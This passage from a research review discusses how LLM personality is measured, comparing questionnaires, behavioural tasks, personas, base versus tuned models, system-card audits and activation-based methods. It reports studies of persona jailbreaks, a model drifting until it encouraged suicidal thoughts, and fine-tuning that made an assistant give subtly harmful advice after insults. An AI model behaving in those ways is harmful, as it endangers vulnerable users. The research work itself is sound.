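Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after training to follow instructions. After training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less for most traits. The researchers then gave the behavioural tasks to these six trained models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

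I don't think this part of the study is much evidence about characters. The links between traits and behaviour come from repeated runs of each model under default system prompts, with different temperatures and random seeds. A trained model describes itself similarly in all these runs, so there is little variation in the trait for behaviour to correlate with. Calculating alpha over nearly identical respondents has the same problem.

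In the more relevant persona experiment, Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy predicted which runs had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the persona by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95). The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the prompt styles, and not all of these values were distinguishable from zero. A persona with high self-regulation also changed the self-reports as intended but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. They conclude that such prompts change how a model describes itself without giving it a matching disposition.

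The same group's follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, replaced the trait words with 30 short character descriptions. Self-descriptions became steadier across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But nine models' intentions had failed to predict their behaviour across separate conversations, and none of the nine improved enough to pass. In the honesty task, adding characters lowered a fairly strong correlation of 0.53 to 0.38.

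An experiment with a board game gave a similar result. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, had four models set priorities for a game of world conquest as each of 50 personas. When the models set the priorities directly, different personas led to similar play. In another version, the models answered a questionnaire in character, about matters such as expanding into less contested regions, and a fixed rule turned their answers into priorities. The personas then differed more, in ways that fit their descriptions. The models could evidently work out how a persona would describe its play, but they made little use of this when setting priorities directly.

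### Measuring behaviour by the probability of a reply

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. These requests are much closer than a card game to what most people do with a chatbot. In one request, somebody wonders whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

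The replies come from an earlier dataset, for which 681 people rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires about their personality and values. A reply counts as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it, with a correlation of at least 0.30. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely a model was to write each reply, word for word. To score a trait, they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities in two steps:

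$$a_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \log p_{sj}, \qquad \text{trait score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} a_s$$

Here $p_{sj}$ is the probability of the *j*-th trait-linked reply to request *s*, $n_s$ is the number of such replies, and $N$ is the number of requests with at least one. The first step averages within each request, so a request with three agreeable replies counts no more than a request with one.

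The researchers ranked the Big Five traits from strongest to weakest in each of eight open models, and did the same for ten basic values such as security and benevolence. Two questionnaires about the same traits or values gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. Questionnaire rankings agreed much less with rankings from reply probabilities, with correlations of about 0.3 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits.

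A ranking of five traits is a crude measure. Long replies also have low probabilities whatever their content, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for length. The two methods measure things that are at least partly related, because people's questionnaire results predicted which replies new participants identified with.

The replies are still a noisy measure. In the human ratings, the value linked to a reply explained only 8.4% of the variation between replies, where about 2.3% would be expected by chance. For the models, it explained no more than would be expected by chance. The 40-item values questionnaire was much less noisy, with the intended value explaining 53% of the variation in the models' answers.

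### Items that give away the trait

Song and colleagues suspected that the models' questionnaire answers were consistent because it is easy to tell what the items measure. "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, while the cinema problem has no obvious link to any trait or value. They showed seven of the models an item and a definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. People might also do badly on the replies, because their labels come from correlations rather than their wording.

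A model can recognize the trait behind a single item without recognizing the whole questionnaire, so giving each item in a new chat doesn't prevent this. The researchers therefore rewrote the items to hide the trait. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the 44-item Big Five inventory, the share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. In the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models.

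This is good evidence that obvious wording makes Big Five answers more consistent, but rewriting an item can change more than the cue, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. For example, someone who keeps talking when everyone else has finished sounds more tiresome than someone who is talkative, so a model that prefers flattering answers might rate the new item lower. The new items may also measure extraversion less well.

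A model told to play a disagreeable man could therefore answer consistently without having any idea how he treats people.

### Demographic personas on both measures

To test whether personas change a model's replies in the same way as its questionnaire answers, Song and colleagues gave seven models personas such as a man, a woman, a left-wing person or someone over 80. They measured how each persona shifted the model's ten values from their defaults, and compared that shift with how the same group differs in the European Social Survey. A similarity of 1 means that the shift and the group's difference have the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.

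| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, most personas changed the values in the right direction but far too much. Relative to the spread of values in the default profile, the changes were more than three times as large as the differences between real groups. Suchecki and Florès found similar exaggeration in survey answers. The personas also changed the reply probabilities, but on average these changes were unrelated to the real differences.

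Song and colleagues interpret the opposite signs in the last column as a lack of coherent direction, but there may be a simpler explanation. Men differ from the average in roughly the opposite way to women, so if every persona text changed a model's replies in the same way, the similarity would be positive for one sex and about equally negative for the other. The table shows roughly this pattern for sex, politics and education. If so, the change is a general reaction to having a persona, and it could hide a smaller difference between the male and female personas.

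Comparing the two personas with each other, rather than each with the default, would remove the change they share. If the remaining difference resembled the one between real men and women, the models would be expressing the personas after all. The five replies could also be a limitation, because an 80-year-old character might write something unlike any of them.

### The same models before and after instruction tuning

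Song and colleagues also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On the original values questionnaire, the intended value explained 42% of the variation in the base models' answers and 61% in the tuned models' answers. With the disguised items, it explained 45% for both. Tuning therefore seems to make answers more consistent mainly when the model can recognise what an item is about. The pattern was the same in all four pairs, which gives *p* = 0.0625, though a test on only four pairs can't give a much lower value. The Big Five inventory showed no consistent pattern.

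Tuning raised the questionnaire scores for socially desirable values in 11 of 12 comparisons, much as it raised agreeableness in the study by Han and colleagues. In the reply probabilities, the same values rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes in the replies were still similar from one model pair to another, with an average similarity of 0.78, but they did not resemble the changes in the questionnaire scores, with a similarity of −0.10. A rise in questionnaire scores after post-training is therefore evidence about how the assistant persona describes itself, but not necessarily about the advice it gives.

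### Stated beliefs and later actions

Other studies compare what a model expects of its characters, or what the characters say about themselves, with how the characters then behave. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three open models how traits such as age or openness affect the amount sent, then had the models play as 50 personas.

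The models often ranked groups in roughly the right order, though their accuracy varied a lot by model and by how they were asked. They were much worse at predicting the size of the effects. When asked for dollar amounts, all three overestimated how much of the variance in the amounts sent would be explained by a character's openness, by more than 50 percentage points compared with their actual play.

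Putting a model's own predictions into the prompt brought its behaviour closer to them in both Llama models, raising the rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 in one and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the other. In Gemma 2, the correlation fell from 0.40 to about zero. When the researchers supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, none of the models followed them well. The researchers also asked models to forecast their own moves as a particular character over several rounds, and the errors usually grew the further ahead the models forecast.

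In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed each character alone about its opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and about its openness to persuasion. They then had pairs of characters discuss the topic, and another model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

The broad results for Gemma 3 12B looked human, with average agreement falling from 3.76 between characters with the same opinion to 1.90 between those with opposite ones. More detailed predictions failed. Agreement reached 4.8 when both characters strongly liked something, but only 2.6 when both strongly disliked it. Among pairs with opposite opinions, the least open characters agreed the most, and telling characters to take a firm stance slightly increased agreement.

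Across nine models, one broad prediction held in five and the other in seven, but none of the four detailed predictions held in more than one. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The extra agreement between stubborn opponents could come from an agreeable assistant persona, but checking this would require a run without the assigned personas. The low score for shared dislikes could have another cause, such as the judge mistaking disagreement with the statement for disagreement between the speakers.

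### Stories and inkblots instead of self-report

Projective tests look for signs of personality in how someone responds to an ambiguous picture, an inkblot or the beginning of a sentence, without asking about the trait itself. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted three such tests for characters played by models that can read images. They made new pictures, inkblots and sentence openings because models have probably seen the classic ones in training.

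In each session, the character tells stories about eight pictures, describes ten inkblots and completes 20 sentences. A second model scores the responses. For example, it rates each story on eight scales, including self-esteem and the handling of aggression. A third step turns the scores into an estimate of a Big Five trait, or of the risk of depression or suicide.

When the prompt encouraged socially desirable answers, questionnaire results shifted systematically, most strongly for suicidal thoughts. Responses to the projective tests did not clearly shift in either direction. With Qwen3, the projective estimate of depression changed about ten times as much as the questionnaire estimate over a long counselling conversation, and in the direction a clinician would expect. But questionnaires were slightly better at recovering personality traits when the prompt contained only the persona.

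Song and colleagues found that a model can match its answers to a label on ordinary test items, and projective tests make this harder. But psychologists dispute the validity of projective tests even in people, and a larger change isn't necessarily a more accurate one. The scores also depend on a second model's interpretation. A story told as Soprano is still something the character says, so it can't replace a test of what he does with a debt.

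### How large a gap to expect

A difference between self-report and behaviour doesn't prove that something is wrong with the model, because people show such differences too. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, correlations between broad traits and particular behaviours in people rarely exceed 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, making a character two standard deviations more agreeable should increase its conformity by only 0.4 standard deviations. So the small effects that Han and colleagues found are less surprising than they seem, although a tester would still want them to be in a consistent direction.

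Questions about a specific behaviour predict it better than questions about broad traits. To predict whether a model playing Soprano will collect a debt, for example, it is better to ask about debts than about sympathy. In people, the intention to do something correlates with doing it at about 0.47. For the models, the correlation averaged 0.40 over three tasks when the questionnaire was still in the conversation, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

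The tasks from Yang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, since they are known to work in people. The researchers told 14 models to be high or low in each Big Five trait, with targets of 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In 12 of the models, behaviour was further from the target than self-reports were. Averaged over all 14, the distance was 0.44 points for self-reports and 0.59 for behaviour.

Yang and colleagues emphasize the difference, but the second figure is also evidence that personas affect behaviour. If a model behaved the same under both personas, its average distance from the targets of 4 and 2 would be at least 1 point. All 14 models had a smaller average distance, though the smallest model was only just below 1. People wouldn't match the targets exactly either. With a correlation of 0.4 between trait and task, people with a trait score of 4 would score about 3.4 on the task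 on average, which is 0.6 from the target. By this rough calculation, the models' characters follow their traits about as closely as people do. However, the task score includes the character's explanation, where a model can simply describe the persona.

Stronger models haven't clearly closed the gap between self-report and behaviour. Without personas, the average squared difference between the two was 0.445 in people and larger in 11 of the 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.505) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.834). Within the Qwen3 family it grew with size, from 0.234 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 1.541 for the 235-billion one. The 8-billion model had the lowest figure of all, but only because it gave middling answers to everything. Prompting models to name their traits, relate them to the situation and plan a consistent action before deciding reduced the gap by 21% on average.

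Richer personas are a more promising remedy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built characters from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The characters matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70% for characters based on demographic facts. The interview-based characters also predicted behaviour in economic games comparably well.

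A longer persona description isn't always better, though. In a travel booking task, *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that a backstory written by a language model helped one model but made two others' choices less varied. Characters with higher incomes still chose comfort more often, as expected. Personas may affect behaviour most when they include a fact directly relevant to the decision.

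### What agreement and disagreement imply

Comparing in-character answers with behaviour is most informative when the tester has results for several characters, and also for the model without a persona on both the inventory and the task.

| Inventory in character | Behaviour in character | Likely subject of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the character | Changes in the predicted direction, in several models | The assigned character |
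| Matches the character | Stays at the no-persona default | The character's self-description only; the assistant persona may be making the choices |
| Matches the character | Changes in the same way for every character | The self-description only; the behaviour reflects the model's reaction to having a persona |
| Matches the character | Changes as predicted in some models only | The pairing of character and model |
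| Matches the character | Follows the inventory only when both are in one chat | The setting, including the inventory itself |
| Stays at the default | Stays at the default | The assistant persona, if the character should differ from it |
| Stays at the default | Changes in the predicted direction | The assistant persona; the inventory has missed the character |

The second row is ambiguous if the task is a poor measure of the trait. The tester should check that the task can separate characters before concluding that the assistant is making Soprano's choices. One way is to add a sentence to the persona that settles the decision. If a Soprano who "never forgives a debt" still forgives one, the result isn't explained by the task being too subtle. If he now collects the debt, the original persona may not have settled the decision.

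A character's inventory answers and choices in a task can also agree just because a phrase in the prompt, such as "extremely disagreeable", determines both. A better test describes the character through events in his life without naming any traits, and uses a decision unlike any of those events.

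## Auditing the assistant persona versus the base model

Few people who commission an audit of a language model care how it plays Tony Soprano. They want to know whether a product is fit to release, and they hope to read a sentence such as "the model is low in neuroticism". An auditor could write that sentence in answer to any of three questions:

- What is the deployed assistant like?
- Which traits persist whatever character the model plays?
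- What did the base model bring, before post-training?

A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website mainly needs to know about the assistant persona. A company that lets customers design companion characters needs to know what all those characters will have in common. Developers can test the base model to decide whether to look for the source of an unwanted trait in the pre-training text or in later training.

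### Auditing the assistant and its characters

To audit the deployed assistant, the tester should use the same system prompt, safeguards and tools that its users get. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt also improved the handling of harmful requests. An audit of the bare model would therefore describe something slightly different from what people use on claude.ai.

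The tester then samples the situations the product will face, including long conversations and users who are upset or rude, and gives a personality inventory and some behavioural tasks in each. If the scores differ a lot between situations, an average would hide those differences, which are what the client most needs to know.

To find traits that persist across characters, a tester needs a crossed design and target scores from outside the model. The tester then looks for a shift that all the characters share or a pull toward the default. This works only if the model is playing the characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues gave three open models roles close to an assistant's work, such as researcher or lawyer, and asked them questions like "What is your name?" Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger, but it answered that its name was Qwen and that it was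 a large language model.

The tester's clerk or nurse character could also be just the assistant with a job title. The character's scores would then make the assistant's traits seem to carry over to other characters. Asking each character who it is, in a separate chat, should catch most such cases.

Developers can compare a released model with a version that has no safeguards, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic, for example, mentions a "helpful-only" version of its models. If both versions play villains equally mildly, refusal training probably isn't what softens the villains.

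### Why a base model has no neutral respondent

A post-trained model has an obvious default character to test, but a base model only continues documents. The words "I worry about things" could come from a survey form, a forum for new parents or a psychology textbook, and each implies a different speaker. If a base model keeps many possible speakers open, as Shanahan and colleagues describe, the probability of an answer *x* after a prompt *c* is roughly

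$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\; p(x \mid k, c)$$

where *k* runs over the possible speakers. Suppose there are only two kinds, worriers who score 4 for neuroticism and calm people who score 2. If an opening in the style of a health forum makes a worrier 70% likely, the average score is 3.4. If the style of a consultancy's website makes a worrier 10% likely, the average is 2.2. The network is the same in both cases, and it never produces a speaker who scores 3.4.

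The chat format also affects what a test measures. Marks and colleagues cite an early prompt that used fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" to turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. A tester who uses this format on a base model measures the sort of assistant that the label and the examples suggest.

A few leading words can prompt even a post-trained model to play a character. When a tester began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of rogue AIs in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the network completed the sentence with a plausible secret for an AI character. If so, an auditor who took the reply as evidence of the assistant's own goals would be mistaken.

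That leaves two things to measure in a base model. One is the range of speakers it produces when the prompt says little, which the tester should report as a distribution for each kind of document. The other is how it portrays people whom the prompt describes in detail, and this is the part that bears on inventory scores. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose a model whose developer has released both the base and the post-trained version, such as Google's Gemma 2 27B.
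2. Introduce the same characters in several kinds of document, for example an interview, a diary and a completed questionnaire. Include a few sample answers on unrelated subjects, so that the format is clear.
3. Read off the probability of each answer option. A base model asked to write freely may continue with another question instead of an answer.
4. Give exactly the same texts to the post-trained version, first as plain text and then in the chat format.
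5. Compare every score with the character's target.

Comparing the base and post-trained models on identical plain text shows the effect of the later training, and comparing plain text with chat in the post-trained model shows the effect of the format. If the base model's Soprano is as brutal as he should be and only the post-trained model's is mild, post-training made him mild.

The sample answers matter because a base model can do badly on the test even if it can portray the character. Llama 2's base model gave nearly random answers to biography prompts that its post-trained version handled well, but the base model may not have continued the text as a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the base versions of their main models, so only they can run this audit on Claude or GPT.

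### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, describes an audit of the assistant in which an outside psychiatrist assessed an early snapshot over about 20 hours. The psychiatrist used the approach of psychodynamic therapy, in which the client says whatever comes to mind, even if it is rude or makes no sense, and the therapist looks for hidden patterns and conflicts.

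The sessions lasted thirty minutes and took place three or four times a week. Each block of four to six hours was one conversation, so the model's context contained all its earlier responses from that block but nothing from previous blocks. Twenty hours amounts to only three to five conversations.

The psychiatrist found three core concerns in the model: loneliness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The main emotions were curiosity and anxiety. The model showed excellent contact with reality and good impulse control, but also exaggerated worry, constant self-monitoring and compulsive compliance. The psychiatrist found no signs of psychosis or severe personality disturbance.

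The overall judgement was a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". In this tradition, "neurotic" is the mildest of three levels, the others being borderline and psychotic, so the judgement is more favorable than it sounds. It doesn't mean a high Big Five neuroticism score, although exaggerated worry would raise one.

These findings can describe the assistant persona of an early snapshot while it talks to a psychiatrist about itself. The therapy setting may explain much of what was found. In the PsAIch experiments, the same products seemed anxious as therapy clients but not as interview respondents. The system card reports no comparable interview outside therapy. It also describes the model as "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word", and a client that attentive may supply the conflicts the therapist is looking for.

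Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory, points out that the model has no life history and no memory between conversations, and doesn't treat the psychodynamic terms as evidence of underlying human-like processes. But it also predicts from the assessment that Claude will judge its own behaviour accurately, even under internal conflict, because that behaviour seems to arise from a stable personality capable of self-reflection.

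An assessment by Eleos AI, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems, in the same document gives a reason for doubt. Eleos conducted 259 interviews with two other intermediate versions of the model and also ran automated tests. The model was fairly consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say that it liked creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

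The psychiatrist also designed a test that doesn't depend on a long relationship. It had 400 emotionally charged prompts, meant to provoke eight psychological defences such as denial and projection, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 2% of Mythos Preview's responses as showing a defence, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

This is better evidence for comparing models, since every model got the same prompts. But the judge is also a Claude model, and may rate newer Claude models' way of talking as healthy because it resembles its own. Human clinicians could score a sample without knowing which model wrote each response, which would show whether the judge has this bias. A second psychiatrist could independently interview the same snapshot to show how much of the longer assessment depends on the clinician.

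### Later system cards

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a long assessment of the model's welfare but lists no clinician's evaluation. Unlike many personality studies, it states its subject: "we focus on the Claude assistant character". Anthropic treats individual running instances as the entities that might have welfare, and assumes that traits such as preferences carry over between instances.

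The assessment relies mainly on automated interviews. Claude Opus 4.7 interviewed Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each of 41 questions about its circumstances, varying its own style and persona. Mythos 5.1's average self-rating was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and its answers were highly consistent. About a thousand conversations, instead of three to five, give a much firmer idea of how the assistant usually describes itself.

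A consistent self-description isn't necessarily true. Mythos 5.1's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. Anthropic concedes that character, tone, awareness of the test and welfare could all affect the results, and that it can't yet cleanly separate their effects. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment in the next card, for Mythos 5.2 in November.

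### The Assistant Axis

Researchers with access to the weights can try to avoid relying on the model's self-description. Each layer of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations, and similar kinds of text produce similar lists. Lu and colleagues used activations to locate the assistant among the other characters a model can play.

The researchers wrote 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and beehive, with five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role for each model. A judge model removed the answers in which the model being tested hadn't taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers, so each role became one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They did the same for the assistant, using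 prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.

The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were toward one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters toward the other. The default assistant was almost at the edge, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. Along the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's average activations and the average over all fully played roles:

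$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Adding or subtracting this vector while the model writes affects which character the model plays. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end, the debugger stopped identifying as Qwen and introduced himself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

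### The axis before post-training

The researchers looked for the same structure in base models in two ways. In one, they had the base version of Gemma read answers written by the post-trained version, and found almost identical main directions in both. This suggests that the base model already distinguishes these kinds of speaker when it reads them. But it didn't write the answers, so the result can't show that it would play the roles in the same way.

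In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had them continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When the base models were pushed toward the assistant end, the speakers in their text were more often therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often.

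In Gemma, the same push reduced mentions of traits such as anxious and impatient. In Llama, the other notable change was a drop in words like creative and curious. At least in Gemma, then, some of an assistant's calm may come from the helpful people in the pre-training text. This finding is about the kind of person the assistant resembles, and the base model can still write anxious people whenever a document calls for them.

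### When the assistant drifts

A score for the assistant persona is a poor guide to a model's behavior if the model stops playing the assistant. To see when that happens, Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed AI consciousness. In one conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged thoughts of suicide.

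The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position relative to the assistant persona, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position moved from one turn to the next. Technical questions and small, well-defined requests kept models near the assistant persona, while demands to reflect on their own workings or describe their experience moved them away from it.

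A psychodynamic interview includes many such demands. None of the three models is Claude, and in these conversations the user was the one in distress, so we can't conclude that Mythos Preview drifted with its psychiatrist. Anthropic could check by tracking the model's position on a similar axis throughout the sessions. An inventory given afterwards might not help, because plain questionnaire items resemble the small requests that keep a model near the assistant persona. The answers could therefore describe a different character from the one in the interview.

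The researchers also found a way to limit drift. Whenever the activations *h* fall below a floor *τ* along the axis, they raise them to the floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

The vector *v* has length 1. If the current position is 3 and the floor is 5, the rule adds two units of *v*. If the position is already above 5, the rule changes nothing. Setting the floor at about the assistant's typical value cut harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around their safeguards, without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

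The same intervention could help with Soprano, since Frising and Balcells used Llama 3.3 70B to play him. A tester could give the model the agreeableness items in character, with and without the floor on its activations. If Soprano's answers stay the same and the model's activations were already at the assistant's usual level, the model may have been answering as the assistant doing an impression of him. If he becomes much kinder with the floor in place, the model was further from the assistant persona when it gave his ordinary answers.

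### Trait scores from activations

The Assistant Axis measures resemblance to one character. A persona vector is a similar direction for a single trait, such as neuroticism. It runs from the activations of a model told to avoid the trait to those of a model told to show it. Ma and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with using such vectors to monitor deployed models for changes in character and to filter out training data that would cause an unwanted trait. The scoring method of Ma and colleagues combines the position of a neutral prompt along the vector with a judge's ratings of the two extremes.

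One strength of the method is that it doesn't penalize a model for being bad at acting. Suppose the judge rates a model's anxious replies 90 and its calm replies 10, and the neutral activations lie a fifth of the way from calm to anxious. The score is 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26. Suppose another model acts anxiety only half as strongly, so that its anxious replies are rated 50 and their activations lie half as far from the calm ones. The same neutral activations are then two fifths of the way from calm to anxious, and the score is still 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26.

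This works only if ratings rise in proportion to the activations, as Ma and colleagues assume they approximately do. If post-training softens the anxious wording but doesn't change the activations, the judge's rating falls from 90 to 50 while the neutral position stays at a fifth. The score then drops to 18, although the neutral behaviour hasn't changed.

The scale also has a floor. If an assistant's neutral activations lie beyond the calm extreme, the method moves them back to it. An assistant that is calmer by default than when told to be calm would therefore get its calm rating as its score, however much calmer its default is. This could easily affect neuroticism scores, since assistants tend to score low on that trait.

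### Whether an internal measure escapes the question

Unlike an inventory, an internal measure doesn't require the model to describe itself, and the tester can take it during ordinary work. It can also reveal how the model interprets its situation. In one long test, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well on the surface. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words, and some of its descriptions were of a synthetic conversation under evaluation, though nothing in the conversation had mentioned a test. This doesn't show that the model would treat a real user worse, but it is a reason to check.

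Whose personality the score describes still depends on the text the model is processing. Activations describe the assistant when they come from a chat with no persona, and Llama's portrayal of Soprano when they come from Soprano's answers. The same goes for the neutral prompt that Ma and colleagues use. Their two extremes are performances, which the judge rates by the words alone.

Very different characters can also have similar positions on an axis. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant therefore shows that the model may be playing another character, but not which one.

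Internal measures are most useful when they repeat the comparisons of the crossed design. For example, a tester can measure neuroticism both in the answers of 40 characters and in the model's activations as it plays them. If an anxious character's answers are too calm but the activations show the expected level of neuroticism, something is probably softening the wording late in the model's processing. If the activations also show too little neuroticism, the portrayal itself has changed. Calm wording can shift the activations too, so the tester needs a control, such as a calm character who is nothing like an assistant.

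### Traits that an assistant picks up from stories

Another way to find out what the assistant resembles is to change the training and see which characters the assistant copies. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6 on short stories about human characters. In each training example, the user asked for a story and the model replied with one. The researchers then tested the assistant in ordinary chats.

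In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which a helpful character gives someone advice. In 100 of these stories, the other person insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In test conversations after this training, the assistant never gave harmful advice to polite users. When the user insulted it, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, on subjects the stories hadn't covered. Without the harmful stories in the training, the rate after insults was below 1%.

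This assistant would have passed an audit that used only polite questions. Kimi behaved similarly, though it sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without the training. The researchers read some of those conversations and concluded that Kimi had taken the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safe advice. An audit that uses a rude test user therefore needs to run the same test on the model without the training.

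Preferences can transfer without anyone stating them. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at dislike by describing fingers that pause on the keyboard. Kimi's assistant then chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

The assistant adopts the habits of some characters in its training stories more than others. In some datasets, helpful characters respond to a certain phrase by talking about bees, and dismissive characters respond to it by talking about crows. The assistant mostly talked about bees. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habits more often. Base models trained on the stories showed the same pattern when example dialogues were used to bring out each persona.

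A habit can belong to a type of character, which affects all three audits. An audit of the polite assistant may miss what the same network does when it plays a sarcastic companion, and an audit of a cast of characters would miss it too if all of them were likeable. A base model may also have habits that appear only when the prompt calls for a certain type of character.

The method also provides an independent check on the Assistant Axis because it uses behaviour instead of activations. The assistant adopted more from characters with ties to elite universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones. The researchers infer that the network represents the assistant as closer to the characters with elite ties. They doubt that those characters' greater credibility explains the result, because earlier work found that a source's credibility had no effect on the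 beliefs a model acquired in training.

*Story Imprinting* suggests that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. In that model, according to Marks and colleagues, training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Somebody who writes a story about a vengeful adviser on request isn't necessarily vengeful, so the model seems to predict little change. But the assistant took on the behaviour of a character inside its own reply. This is roughly the reverse of bleed-through, since traits pass from the characters to the assistant.

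### Rewriting "the model is low in neuroticism"

Suppose an auditor gives a model a Big Five inventory with no persona, gets a neuroticism score of 1.8 out of 5, and writes that the model is low in neuroticism. After further tests (the results here are invented), the auditor could replace that sentence with three others.

A report on the assistant might read, "When asked to describe itself as an AI system, the released assistant scored 1.8 out of 5 for neuroticism in new chats and 3.1 as a therapy client. It expressed distress in 4% of runs on coding tasks that could not succeed." Impossible tasks are a sensible place to look for distress because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's negative emotion in use came almost entirely from failed tasks. Marks and colleagues also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro's expressions of panic while playing Pokémon coincided with worse reasoning.

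Across 40 characters, the model's portrayals scored on average 0.5 points lower in neuroticism than readers' ratings of the same characters. The gap was 0.9 points for the 20 most anxious characters and 0.1 points for the other 20. The model makes anxious characters too calm, but many of these portrayals may still score above the middle of the scale, and it would be wrong to describe those as low in neuroticism.

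When the same characters were presented as plain text, the base model scored 0.1 points below the readers' ratings and the post-trained model scored 0.5 points below. About four fifths of the post-trained model's shift therefore came with post-training. The base model's 0.1-point gap is a small error in how it portrays people rather than a low score of its own.

| Subject of the claim | Evidence it needs | False reassurance it could give |
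|---|---|---|
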